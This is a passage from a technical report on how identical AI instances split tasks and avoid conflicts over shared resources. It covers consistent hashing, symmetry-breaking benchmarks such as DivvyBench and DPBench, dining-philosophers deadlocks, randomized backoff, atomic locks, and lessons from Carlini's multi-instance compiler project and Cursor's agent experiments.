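If instance 1 crashes, tasks 1, 5 and 9 stay undone, because the others don't know about the crash. An operator who notices it can give the remaining instances new numbers and a new count, but this reassigns most of the work. Ertl (2024), in *JumpBackHash*, calculates that when the number of workers rises from *n* to *n* + 1, a fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) of the tasks change owner under the remainder rule. Only 1/(*n* + 1) of them have to move to give the new worker an equal share. When a fifth instance joins four others, the rule moves 80% of the tasks, although moving 20% would be enough. The extra moves waste effort if the instances have already read the code for their old tasks.

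Consistent hashing is a family of methods that move only the necessary tasks. In the simplest version that Ertl describes, the task's name serves as the seed for a series of random numbers, one for each instance, and the instance with the lowest number takes the task. Every instance can compute the whole table for itself. Here is an example with made-up numbers:

| Task | Instance 0 | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Instance 3 | Owner | Owner if instance 1 leaves |
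|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | 62 | 17 | 45 | 80 | 1 | 2 |
| Lexer | 8 | 51 | 93 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Tests | 71 | 66 | 24 | 59 | 2 | 2 |
| Manual | 35 | 12 | 77 | 28 | 1 | 3 |

When instance 1 leaves, only its two tasks move. *MementoHash* (2023) calls this property minimal disruption. When a fifth instance joins, it takes a task only if it has the lowest of the five numbers, which happens a fifth of the time.

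JumpBackHash itself is much faster for large systems, but workers can leave only in the reverse of the order they joined. That doesn't suit crashes, which can happen to any instance. With sixteen instances, the simple version is fast enough and handles departures in any order.

The lowest-number rule also limits the harm when instances disagree about who is still running. Suppose one of sixteen instances wrongly believes another has crashed. Under the lowest-number rule, it does all its own tasks and duplicates a few of the other's. Under the remainder rule, it starts dividing by 15 instead of 16, and only about one in sixteen of the tasks it takes is its own.

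#### Paying for overlap

Instances that can't detect crashes can protect against them by giving every task more than one owner, such as the instances with the two lowest numbers. Suppose sixteen instances divide a long list and four crash. With one owner for each task, 25% of the tasks are left undone. With two owners the share falls to 5%, and with three to 0.7%.

Giving each task two owners doubles the work, but choosing tasks at random would cover fewer of them for the same effort. If each instance did a random eighth of the tasks, the twelve surviving instances would miss 20% of them. Each instance can also do its own tasks before its backup tasks, so that an operator can stop them all once every task is done. These methods don't suit tasks like sending refunds, where a duplicate does harm.

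### Labels without a rule

Developers often give instances names such as Leader and Follower without saying what each should do. Yuan and colleagues study this with DivvyBench, the test described earlier that gives a pair of instances ten steps to collect all eight targets. The targets are balls on a table, areas for drones to survey or places to search in an apartment. The two instances must separate to collect light targets and meet to collect heavy ones. Each episode has eight light targets, eight heavy ones or four of each.

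A perfect pair would need four steps for the light targets, eight for the heavy ones and six for the mixture. One instance alone would finish the light targets in eight steps, so a pair that runs out of time does worse than a single instance.

In the main experiments, both instances ran Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at a temperature of 0.7, with the model's built-in thinking mode off. Their prompts even stated that the label Leader or Follower was the only difference between them. Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of reasoning, with 150 episodes for each kind of task:

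| What the prompt asks for | Light targets | Heavy targets | Both kinds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most useful action | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
| The option that stands out | 47.3% | 42.0% | 50.0% | 46.4% |
| No arbitrary conventions | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 53.3% |
| A prediction of the partner, then a response | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

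At temperature zero, pairs with bare labels never completed an episode with light targets. Both instances picked the same obvious ball and collided, then revised their choices in the same way and collided again.

#### Why prediction helps copies part but not meet

An instance that expects its partner to take the red ball takes a different one. This can help even if the prediction is wrong, because the pair only needs to end up with different balls. With light targets, the predictions were right only about 30% of the time, and seeing the partner's past choices didn't improve them. This is probably because the partner makes the same prediction and also moves away from the red ball.

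With heavy targets, the predictions were right more than 90% of the time, but the instances would usually have met without predicting. When several balls were equally obvious, the instances' private draws could lead them to different predictions, and they then went to different balls.

### Giving the label a meaning

Theory of Scene, the method that Yuan and colleagues propose, needs no training. It adds instructions to each prompt that take the instance through three steps:

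1. Decide whether the labels already divide the work, as when a Chef owns the oven, or whether everyone is working on the same targets.
2. Decide whether each target needs everyone at once, exactly one instance, or a series of stages.
3. Put the targets in an order that everyone can work out, and apply a rule. Everyone takes the first target that needs them all. Targets that need one instance go to different instances according to their labels. If the work has stages, each instance does its own.

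In one episode with heavy and light balls, both instances chose the red ball to start because it was the first heavy one on the list. Once only light balls remained, the Leader took the orange ball and the Follower took the purple one.

The prompt gives the instances part of the rule for dividing the work, although Yuan and colleagues describe them as deriving the division from the scene. It instructs each instance to take its share of an ordered list according to its label and leave the rest, which is a general form of a partition rule. The instances still have to recognize which rule applies and find a common order, and the prompt doesn't specify which instance gets which ball.

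The method also doesn't eliminate collisions. With light targets, the two instances collected nothing on 15% of steps, and their choices on the first step overlapped by 22%. They had ten steps in which to recover, so these results don't show that they would do as well in a single round.

#### How much difference is enough

To find out whether the labels mattered, Yuan and colleagues kept the Theory of Scene instructions and changed only how the prompt identified each instance. The table shows success with light targets:

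| Temperature | Identical descriptions | A0 and A1 | Leader and Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 92.7% | 100.0% |
| 0.7 | 12.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.0 | 11.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

The rule doesn't help unless the instances differ in some way, and the labels didn't help without a rule. Pairs with identical descriptions fell far short of the 98% expected from random choice. Word and number labels carry the same information, but the words worked better at temperature zero, perhaps because "Leader" suggests who goes first.

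#### Which instructions matter

Yuan and colleagues also ran two existing tests. In GovSim, five instances share a pool of 100 units for up to 12 rounds. Each privately decides how much to take, and whatever remains then doubles, up to 100. The pool collapses if it falls below 5. In Overcooked, two cooks with the labels Chef and Assistant share a kitchen. The table shows what happened when the prompt left out parts of the method:

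| Version | DivvyBench, both kinds of target | GovSim, share of rounds survived | Overcooked, dishes relative to ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 85.2% | 1.67 |
| No question about who owns the work | 99.3% | 58.1% | 1.45 |
| No question about what each target needs | 18.0% | 67.9% | 1.61 |
| No record of the others' past actions | 100.0% | 81.5% | 1.54 |
| Prediction and response instead | 54.0% | 32.2% | 1.41 |

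In DivvyBench, instances must ask what each target needs because the same pair has to meet on one ball and separate on the next. This question matters little in Overcooked because the recipe already gives the order of the stages. Removing the other instances' past actions made no statistically significant difference, so the method doesn't depend on watching a partner.

Adding both questions to the prediction method raised success to 88.7% with light targets but lowered it to 68.7% with heavy ones. The instances still acted on their private predictions, which could differ even when they had worked out the same order.

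In GovSim, the best steady plan is for the group to take 50 units each round, or 10 per instance, because the remaining 50 then double to 100. The instances usually did this, but some pools collapsed because the instances divided all 100 units among themselves in one round. A single mistake of this kind is enough to end the game.

#### Different lists, more instances and other models

When Yuan and colleagues reversed the list for one instance, pairs using Theory of Scene still completed 99.3% of the episodes with light targets, 93.3% with heavy ones and 83.3% with both. Instances could recover a common order by sorting the names, and they did so in about 62% of their decisions. For pairs that simply chose the most useful action, the reversal raised completion from 40.7% to 94.7% with light targets but cut it from 96.7% to zero with heavy ones. Each instance tended to choose the top of its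 own list, so the reversal separated the pair whether or not separating was useful.

The method stayed close to perfect with teams of up to five. With the other methods, meeting became harder as teams grew because every instance had to select the same heavy target. If each instance selects it with probability 0.9, a team of two succeeds 81% of the time and a team of five 59%.

Predicting every partner also becomes impractical in a large group. With 100 instances in GovSim, one prediction method tried to list almost all the others, and 48% of its decisions were lost because the answer was too long or unreadable. Theory of Scene avoids this, but a group of 100 still needs to use instance numbers to act differently, because the sustainable harvest is half a unit each and the instances can take only whole units. Half of them have to take one unit and the other half nothing.

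Mixing models didn't weaken the method. An instance running Gemma-4-26B and one running Qwen3.5-35B-A3B completed every episode, compared with 83.8% for the prediction method. With the smaller Qwen3.5-9B as the partner, the figures were 98.2% and 66.2%. These are all fairly small open-weight models, and the ball colours and place names in DivvyBench are easy to sort. Instances dividing a vague software project may disagree about what the tasks are before they get to who does them.

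### Drawing numbers at random

An operator who starts instances on many machines may have no convenient way to hand out numbers. Each machine can instead draw a string of *b* random bits, preferably from the operating system, since strings that models invent often repeat. Among *n* instances there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2ᵇ. The chance of any duplicate is therefore about *n*(*n* − 1)/2ᵇ⁺¹, as long as this number is small. More exact figures are:

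| Random bits | 16 instances | 1,000 instances |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 38% | 100% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 99.95% |
| 32 | 1 in 36 million | 0.01% |
| 64 | 1 in 150 quadrillion | 1 in 37 trillion |

Unique numbers alone still don't divide the work. If four instances divide their random numbers by four and use the remainders to choose shares, they get four different shares only 9% of the time, which is no better than picking at random. An instance can work out its rank only if it knows the others' numbers. An operator can collect the numbers and put the full list in every prompt before the work starts. Each instance can then sort the list to find its place, or use the lowest-number hashing rule, which doesn't need ranks.

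#### Agents that broadcast their numbers

In Patil and colleagues' method, the agents broadcast new random numbers to one another at every step. A shared network then chooses each agent's action without using information about agents with lower numbers. It uses only information about the tasks for the agent with the highest number, and adds information about all the other agents for the one with the lowest. The agents can therefore act differently even though they share one network.

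This method also solved a version of the XOR game with three agents and three actions every time. When agents sampled their actions, six standard methods succeeded 50% of the time with two agents and 22% with three. They never succeeded when agents always took the most likely action. A method in which agents choose one after another also succeeded every time, but it relies on a fixed order. Without the ranking, the broadcast method's success rate fell to 50%, and replacing the ranking with unstructured noise in the network didn't help.

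The broadcast in Patil and colleagues' method is one round of communication. They write that the method doesn't rely on synchronized global communication, but acknowledge that the agents have to share their numbers within a single time step. They prove that the best chance of success equals the chance that all the random strings differ. Two agents that each broadcast one random bit therefore succeed only half the time, while ten bits each would raise this to 99.9%.

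Agents that have ranks may also fail to learn how to use them. With five agents and five actions, training failed because random choices earned a reward less than 4% of the time, which gave the network little to learn from. A network trained with two agents and three actions never succeeded when a third agent joined, although random choice would have worked 22% of the time. Developers of language-model agents can avoid this training problem by writing the rule for using ranks into the prompt.

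### Why programmers add agent numbers during training

Programmers who train one network for several agents often include the agent's number in the input. Sharing a network speeds up training because the network learns from every agent's experience, but *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) warns that matching agents then behave identically. It recommends adding a unique identifier as a strong method to try before more complicated ones.

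In theory, adding the agent's number to every observation removes the limitation completely. *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) proves that one shared policy can then represent any set of separate policies. No two agents ever have the same input, so the shared policy can use the number to do whatever that agent's own policy would have done.

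Fu and colleagues found that numbering the agents helped in a game where two agents start at opposite ends of a narrow bridge and one has to wait for the other. A shared network without numbers scored −0.64, while one with numbers scored −0.48, the best possible score. In the combat game StarCraft, numbers raised the win rate on one map from 35% to 89% but made almost no difference on another. The researchers recommend always giving the network some information specific to the agent.

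#### What the numbers cost

Numbers can make it harder for agents to learn to do the same thing. In *HyperMARL* (2024), Tessera, Rahman and colleagues trained agents in one game that rewards different actions and another that rewards identical ones. The table shows average rewards:

| Agents | Differing: no number | Differing: with number | Differing: separate networks | Matching: no number | Matching: with number | Matching: separate networks |
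|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.07 |

Giving each agent a number improved results when the agents had to differ, but by much less than is theoretically possible. A shared network could represent the perfect division but didn't learn it. When the agents had to match, those with numbers earned less reward than those without, which scored perfectly.

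Tessera and colleagues trace the problem to conflicting training updates. When two agents see the same thing but should act differently, an update that improves one agent's action can make the other's worse, because they share weights. When the network received only the agent's number and no observations, the updates hardly conflicted and the agents got better at acting differently. But most tasks require observations, so leaving them out isn't a general solution.

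To fix this, they add a second network that turns each agent's number into a separate set of weights for its policy. In a test where four agents had to spread out, this did as well as training four separate networks. However, the second network can add many parameters.

Programmers usually enter the number as a row of inputs with one place for each agent, putting a 1 in the agent's own place and 0 in the others. This also ties the network to a team size, because a network trained with sixteen places has none for a seventeenth agent. *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the row grows with the team and gives the network only a limited ability to treat agents differently. A language model instead reads its number as ordinary text, so an operator can add another instance by changing the prompts.

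## How can identical instances avoid conflicts over shared resources?

Instances that have divided their tasks can still conflict, because different tasks may need the same file, database or test server. If two instances edit a file at once, one may overwrite the other's changes. A lock prevents this by letting only one instance use a resource at a time. But locks can cause a deadlock, in which every instance waits for a resource another holds, so none can continue.

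### The dining philosophers

The standard example of a deadlock is Edsger Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem. Five philosophers sit around a table, with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat but can pick up only one at a time, and puts both down after eating. AI instances are in the same position if each has to lock two files to make a change and shares one with each neighbour.

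Suppose all five diners follow the rule "take the left fork, then wait for the right one". If they get hungry at the same time, each takes the left fork and finds that a neighbour has the right one. Nobody puts down a fork before eating, so they wait forever. A time limit doesn't help if it is the same for everyone, because they all put down their forks at the same time and then pick them up again at the same time.

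Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, prove that no deterministic rule solves the dining philosophers problem if all the philosophers follow it. Their philosophers start in the same state, send no messages and have no central memory. Only the two philosophers beside a fork can reach it, and either can check that it is free and take it in one uninterruptible step.

The proof is similar to Angluin's for leader election, but here the philosophers act one at a time. A scheduler goes around the table repeatedly, giving each philosopher one move per round. Because they all begin in the same state, they all make the same kind of move, such as "take the left fork if it is free". Each move involves a different fork, so the order doesn't matter, and all five are in the same state again at the end of the round. If one philosopher had two forks at that point, all five would,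 which is impossible with only five forks.

As in the ring of four processors, acting one at a time isn't enough to break the symmetry between the philosophers. Taking turns decides who gets a fork only when two philosophers reach for the same one, and in this proof they never do that in the same round.

### Tossing a coin before each attempt

Lehmann and Rabin's solution is to let each philosopher choose at random which fork to take first:

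1. A hungry philosopher tosses a fair coin to choose the left or right fork.
2. The philosopher waits until that fork is free and takes it.
3. If the other fork is free, the philosopher takes it, eats and puts both down.
4. If the other fork isn't free, the philosopher puts down the first one and goes back to step 1.

With this rule, the probability of a deadlock is zero. The proof relies on there being two neighbours who first reach away from each other, so that the fork between them is the second one each needs. Whoever gets to that fork first can usually eat. When all five philosophers toss their coins, such a pair exists unless all the coins land the same way, which has a probability of 1/16.

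The result holds even if the scheduler uses every past toss to choose an order of turns that keeps the philosophers hungry, as long as everyone keeps getting turns and the order can't depend on future tosses. But it guarantees only that someone eats. Lehmann and Rabin show that such an order can starve all but one philosopher.

They fix this with a second algorithm, in which philosophers signal to their neighbours when they are hungry and each fork records who last used it. A philosopher who was the last to use a fork leaves it alone if the neighbour who shares it is hungry. With probability 1, every philosopher then eventually eats. However, a signal that a neighbour can read is close to a message, as is a readable lock file.

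Both algorithms also depend on the round table. *On the generalized dining philosophers problem* (Herescu and Palamidessi, 2001) shows that neither works for every arrangement of philosophers and forks, and proposes giving the forks random priorities instead. This matters for AI instances because many of them may need the same file, and they rarely share resources in a circle.

### Ordering the forks

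The philosophers don't need to flip coins if something already distinguishes them. For example, four could take the left fork first while the fifth takes the right one first. A deadlock requires all five to hold the fork on the same side, so one philosopher who starts on the other side prevents it.

Numbering the forks also works. If the forks are numbered 1 to 5 and everyone takes the lower-numbered fork first, a philosopher holding one fork can only be waiting for a higher-numbered one. Suppose Ann is waiting for Bob's fork, Bob for Carol's, and so on. The fork numbers rise along this chain, so it can't lead back to Ann, and the last philosopher in it isn't waiting for anyone. At a round table, this rule also makes the philosopher between forks 5 and 1 reach first for the fork on the opposite side from everyone else.

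Ordering the resources is especially convenient for identical AI instances because files already have names. They can all follow the rule "lock the files you need in alphabetical order" without instance numbers or random choices. The rule works for any number of files and any pattern of sharing. But an instance has to know which files it needs before it starts. If it is holding the file "parser" and finds that it also needs "lexer", it has to release "parser" and start again.

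### Language models at the table

DPBench, a benchmark from 2026, has copies of a language model play the philosophers. The standard prompt explains what a deadlock is and asks the group to avoid it. At each step, a copy can grab the left or right fork, release what it holds, or wait. The copies are not identical, because each has its own name and number. If two copies reach for the same fork at once, the program breaks the tie by giving the fork to the one with the lower number.

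The table shows how often five philosophers deadlocked without communicating. It also shows how many meals the whole group ate per step when they all acted at once:

| Player | Deadlock, all act at once | Deadlock, one acts at a time | Meals per step, all act at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% | 0.27 |
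| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% | 0.15 |
| Random actions | 13% | 0% | 0.30 |

Every model deadlocked more often than random players did, though with only 20 or 30 episodes for each, GPT-5.2's rate isn't clearly different from the random one. Random players sometimes put down a fork for no reason, which can keep a deadlock from forming. But this also wastes time, so the three models with the lowest deadlock rates ate more than random players did.

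Acting one at a time removed the problem for three of the models. Claude Opus 4.5 still deadlocked, but in a different way, because its copies waited too much. In the failed episodes, no copy ever held two forks or released one, and the benchmark eventually counted the lack of progress as a deadlock. All five models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

#### What helped

The benchmark's developers then changed the prompt or the rules for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most often. All five copies still acted at once:

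| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard prompt) | 90% | 0.15 |
| Prompt gives the rules but no goal | 100% | 0 |
| Prompt says to predict the neighbours' actions | 5% | 0.59 |
| Prompt says to wait a turn or two sometimes | 0% | 0.28 |
| Even-numbered copies take the right fork first, odd-numbered ones the left | 0% | 0.73 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 0.14 |
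| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Copies remember the last three steps | 85% | 0.15 |

The order based on numbers worked best, but it shared the meals less evenly than any other method, perhaps because the fixed order and the rule for ties kept favouring the same philosophers. It produced the same number of meals in every episode, as a deterministic program would.

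Waiting also prevented deadlocks, but the group ate much less because it spent turns doing nothing. The waiting prompt didn't supply a random number or say exactly when to wait, so only their names or their own sampling could make the copies act differently. The prediction prompt also suggested waiting if everyone was likely to grab a fork, so prediction alone may not explain its success.

One round of messages probably failed because all the copies announced their plans at the same time. Copies that would make the same move can also announce the same plan, and they need another round to respond to each other's announcements.

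Most of the changes were tested in only 20 episodes, so these results are imprecise. A method with no deadlocks in 20 episodes could still have a true deadlock rate of up to about 16%. The results are good evidence that several changes help Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not that a method with a 0% deadlock rate is better than one with 5%. They also don't show how much the changes would help other models.

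#### Why larger groups deadlocked less

Gemini 2.5 Flash's deadlock rate fell from 90% with five philosophers to 10% with ten, and Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 77% to 17%. Random players deadlocked in about 60% of episodes with three philosophers, 13% with five and none with ten.

The usual kind of deadlock requires every philosopher to hold exactly one fork, which is less likely at a larger table. If the philosophers act independently, doubling their number squares the chance that this happens at a given step. For example, a 7.4% chance at each step gives a 90% chance of deadlock within 30 steps. With twice as many philosophers, the chance at each step falls to about 0.55%, and the chance within 30 steps falls to 15%.

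This advantage exists because each fork on the table has only two possible users, however many philosophers there are. It doesn't apply when all the instances want the same resource, because each extra instance then makes a conflict more likely.

### Waiting for a random time

An instance that finds a resource busy can wait and try again, but identical instances that all wait the same amount of time will collide again. tianpan.co's *The thundering herd behind your 429s* (2026) describes 100 workers whose requests to a server all fail together. Each waits one second, and they all return within the same fifth of a second. If the server can handle 60 of them, the other 40 fail together again and are even more closely synchronized than before.

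Programmers often make each wait between retries longer than the last, for example by doubling it, which is called exponential backoff. This gives the server more time between waves of requests, but the requests in each wave still arrive at once. Jitter, a random change to each instance's waiting time, spreads them out.

In *Jitter* (2015), Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, studied clients competing to update the same data and concluded that exponential backoff is good but isn't enough to prevent wasted time and effort. According to tianpan.co, backoff without jitter barely reduced contention in Amazon's simulation. Slides published by USENIX, a computing association, compare the same methods when a quarter of requests fail. Exponential backoff reduced errors but left occasional spikes, and jitter made synchronized spikes rarer.

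Instances that start at different times can still run into this problem later. Brooker describes simulations by Sally Floyd and Van Jacobson in which systems that sent regular messages over a network began by sending them at different times but gradually synchronized. Adding randomness to the timing stopped this.

#### What Ethernet shows about the cost of collisions

The original Ethernet connected nearby computers through one shared cable, and each computer listened for silence before it sent anything. If two started together, both detected the collision, stopped, and waited for a random time before trying again. The average wait doubled after each collision, because repeated collisions suggested that many computers were competing for the cable.

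The designers' model divides time into slots just long enough to detect a collision. If *Q* computers are waiting and each sends in a given slot with probability 1/*Q*, the chance that exactly one sends is at least about 37%, as with the single volunteer. On average, fewer than 1.72 slots pass before one computer gets the cable to itself, however many are waiting.

That loss is small if collisions are short compared with the work. On the experimental network, a slot lasted 16 millionths of a second and a 4,000-bit packet took 1,333 millionths, so competing for the cable used at most about 2% of the time. If a packet were only as long as a slot, competing would use up to 63% of the time. AI instances similarly lose little if they discover a collision within seconds of claiming an hour-long task, but much more if they discover it only when they try to combine their results an hour later.

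Many people doubted that real Ethernets could use their cables efficiently. Boggs, Mogul and Kent tested this by experiment in *Measured Capacity of an Ethernet* (1988). In *Retrospective on "Measured Capacity of an Ethernet"* (2019), Mogul and Kantarjiev report that the network typically performed well even under relatively heavy loads.

One weakness of the original design was that computers waiting for another computer's packet to end all started sending as soon as it did, and so collided. AI instances that watch a lock and try to claim it the moment it becomes free can collide in the same way. They should wait for a random time after the lock becomes free, as well as after a collision.

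#### How much randomness is enough

Raft is a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent across several servers, one of which is the leader. If the other servers receive no messages from the leader for a certain time, they treat it as crashed, and any of them can become a candidate and request votes from the rest. If several become candidates at once, the votes can split so that none of them wins.

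Raft's developers repeatedly crashed the leader of a group of five servers, under conditions that made split votes more likely. When every server waited exactly 150 milliseconds before standing for election, electing a new leader consistently took more than ten seconds. When each waited a random time between 150 and 155 milliseconds, the median time without a leader was 287 milliseconds. With waits between 150 and 200 milliseconds, the longest of 1,000 trials took 513 milliseconds.

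So even a little randomness can help enormously. But Raft's servers exchange messages and can hold another election if the vote is split. Instances that can't do this need to spread out much more. Suppose *n* instances each start at a random time within a period of length *W*, and two of them conflict if they start less than *d* apart. The chance that nobody conflicts is (1 − (*n* − 1)*d*/*W*)ⁿ, as long as the period is long enough to fit them all. If *d* is one second, the chance of at least one conflict is:

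| Instances | Within 10 seconds | Within 1 minute | Within 10 minutes | Within 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 3% | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| 4 | 76% | 19% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 100% | 99% | 33% | 6% |

Random waiting alone is therefore a poor way to protect a resource shared by sixteen instances. It works better with a lock, because then it only has to keep too many instances from trying to take the lock at once.

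Ordinary software should choose the waiting time, since language models asked for a random number often give the same one. The software can use the same number each time. For scheduled jobs, *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, recommends a delay that differs between machines but stays the same on each machine. Any overload then follows a regular pattern, which makes its cause easier to find. The delay gives each instance its own time, much as an instance identifier gives it its own task.

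### Letting the storage decide who is first

An atomic operation can separate instances even if they all do the same thing at the same time, because the system finishes one request before it starts the next. For example, many systems let a program create a file only if no file with that name exists. If sixteen instances try this with the same filename, one succeeds and becomes the leader, and the other fifteen get an error. This works even if the instances have no names of their own, make no random choices and don't know how many of them there are.

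A standard way to avoid conflicts over a shared resource is test-and-set, an operation that sets a stored value to "taken" and returns the previous value. The first requester gets back "free", and later requesters get back "taken". *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* lists test-and-set among the strong building blocks for giving one process at a time access to a resource.

The check and the change must be one operation. Instances that first check whether a file exists and then create it can conflict:

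| Step | Instance 1 | Instance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks for a lock file and finds none | |
| 2 | | Checks for a lock file and finds none |
| 3 | Writes a lock file | |
| 4 | | Writes a lock file over the first |
| 5 | Starts the task | Starts the task |

Both instances followed the rule "don't start if someone has claimed the task", but each check was out of date by the time the instance acted on it. An ordinary program may take only a few microseconds between checking and writing, but a language model may spend seconds or minutes deciding what to do after it reads a file, so another instance has much more time to read the same file. Developers should therefore give instances a single command that claims a task, instead of telling them to check a file and then edit it.

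If a command lets only one instance claim each task, it does no harm for all the instances to prefer the same one. When they all try to claim the first task on a list, one gets it and the rest move on to the second. Sixteen instances cover all sixteen tasks this way, with at most sixteen attempts each, whereas they would cover only about ten by choosing at random.

#### Checking again before writing

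Some systems let everyone read and edit freely but reject a change if someone else has changed the data since the editor last read it. This method, called optimistic concurrency control, avoids the deadlocks that locks can cause, and an instance that crashes doesn't keep others from using the data.

The drawback is wasted work. If sixteen instances revise the same file at the same time and start again after each rejection, one succeeds in each round. The system rejects 15 + 14 + … + 1 = 120 revisions before they all finish. The waste is small if each revision changes a number, but large if each takes a language model ten minutes to write.

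#### Making duplicates harmless

Instances don't need to choose one of themselves to act if repeating the action has no further effect. The Amazon Builders' Library recommends designing services so that programs can safely repeat a request, for example by attaching a token that identifies it. If the service receives the same token again, it doesn't repeat the action.

Instances could also avoid issuing duplicate refunds by each sending its request with the customer's order number as the token, so that the payment system pays only once. They need to choose the same token, so it helps that they are identical. If each chose a random token, the payment system would treat the requests as different and pay several times.

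### Sixteen instances and one Linux kernel

The compiler project that Carlini described in February 2026 shows the uses and limits of a lock. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, sixteen instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler for the programming language C, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor.

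Each instance worked on its own copy of the code. It added a lock file to the shared version, did the work, merged its changes with everyone else's and removed the lock. A new session then started in a fresh environment.

Git could settle competing claims because it normally accepts an update only if that update builds on the latest shared version. If two instances claim the same task at the same time, git accepts the first update and rejects the second. The second instance then has to fetch the latest version, where it finds the first instance's lock file.

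The instances needed locks because, as Carlini reports, Claude usually picked the "next most obvious" problem. Locks let them keep doing this without all working on the same thing, as long as there were many separate problems. At first, hundreds of tests were failing, and each instance could choose a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each instance worked on compiling a different small open-source project, such as the database SQLite.

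The Linux kernel was different because it was one large task. All sixteen instances therefore hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes, so running sixteen was no better than running one.

#### Why the locks didn't help

Locks can assign existing tasks to different instances, but they can't create more tasks. Even if the locks had worked perfectly, one instance would have fixed the bug while the other fifteen waited. The compiler probably had many other bugs, but the instances had to locate them before they could work on them.

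A lock based on a file name also works only if instances use the same name for the same task. If one instance claims "kernel_boot_failure" and another claims "fix_struct_layout", git detects no conflict, even if both are about to fix the same bug. Carlini doesn't report what names the instances used, so it isn't clear how much mismatched names contributed.

A lock on a task also does not protect the code, because two instances with different tasks can still change the same lines. Carlini writes that such merge conflicts were frequent, though Claude could usually resolve them.

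#### Giving each instance a different part of the problem

Carlini solved the problem by using GCC, an established compiler known to work. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the program could switch some of those files to GCC and try again to narrow down the cause. This let the instances find and fix different bugs in different files at the same time.

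The random selection effectively gave each instance a random bug. If 20 files each expose a different bug and each of 16 instances gets one of these files at random, the instances work on about 11 different bugs on average, instead of one. Some instances still duplicate each other's work, and this gets worse as fewer bugs remain. The method also missed bugs that appeared only when Claude's compiler handled two particular files together, so the team needed another technique to find those pairs.

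Carlini used a similar method for routine testing. Each instance could run a random 1% or 10% of the tests to save time. The selection differed between instances, but each instance kept the same one from run to run, so it could tell whether its latest change had broken something. Sixteen independent 10% selections cover about 81% of the tests on average.

In both cases, ordinary software supplied the randomness. The instances could still default to the most obvious problem, because that problem was now different for each of them.

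### When agents manage the locks themselves

Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, had less success with locks in experiments it described in January 2026. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* explains that the company first gave all its agents equal status. The agents used a shared file to see what others were doing, claim a task and record their progress, and they had to lock the file before changing it.

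The agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Some crashed while holding it, tried to acquire it when they already had it, or changed the file without it. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents got only as much done as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Lin adds in *Towards self-driving codebases* that more detailed prompts didn't solve these problems.

Carlini's project used a separate lock for each task, so an instance that held one didn't stop the others from claiming other tasks. Cursor's agents all needed the same lock to claim anything, and they had to release it themselves. A program that acquires the lock, changes the file and releases the lock in one command would leave less room for mistakes. A lock can also expire automatically in case its holder crashes, but then a slow agent may still be working when another takes over.

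Cursor next tried optimistic concurrency control, which was simpler and more reliable. But the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so the project made little progress.

Cursor eventually had some agents plan and others carry out the tasks. In the final design, workers didn't communicate with one another or know about the wider project. Each worked on its own copy of the code and reported to the planner that had created its task. Hundreds of workers could then run at once with few conflicts. The system relied on messages between planners and workers, so it doesn't show what instances can do without communication. Cursor also changed its models and prompts along the way, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the new roles.

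Even with these roles, the agents sometimes ran into the same problem as Carlini's. When Cursor required all the code to be correct before every update, one small mistake could stop the whole project. Many agents then tried to fix it at once and interfered with each other. Cursor solved this by tolerating a small number of errors, so agents could continue their own tasks and leave each mistake for another agent to fix. Lin suggests giving a separate version of the code a final round of fixes before release.
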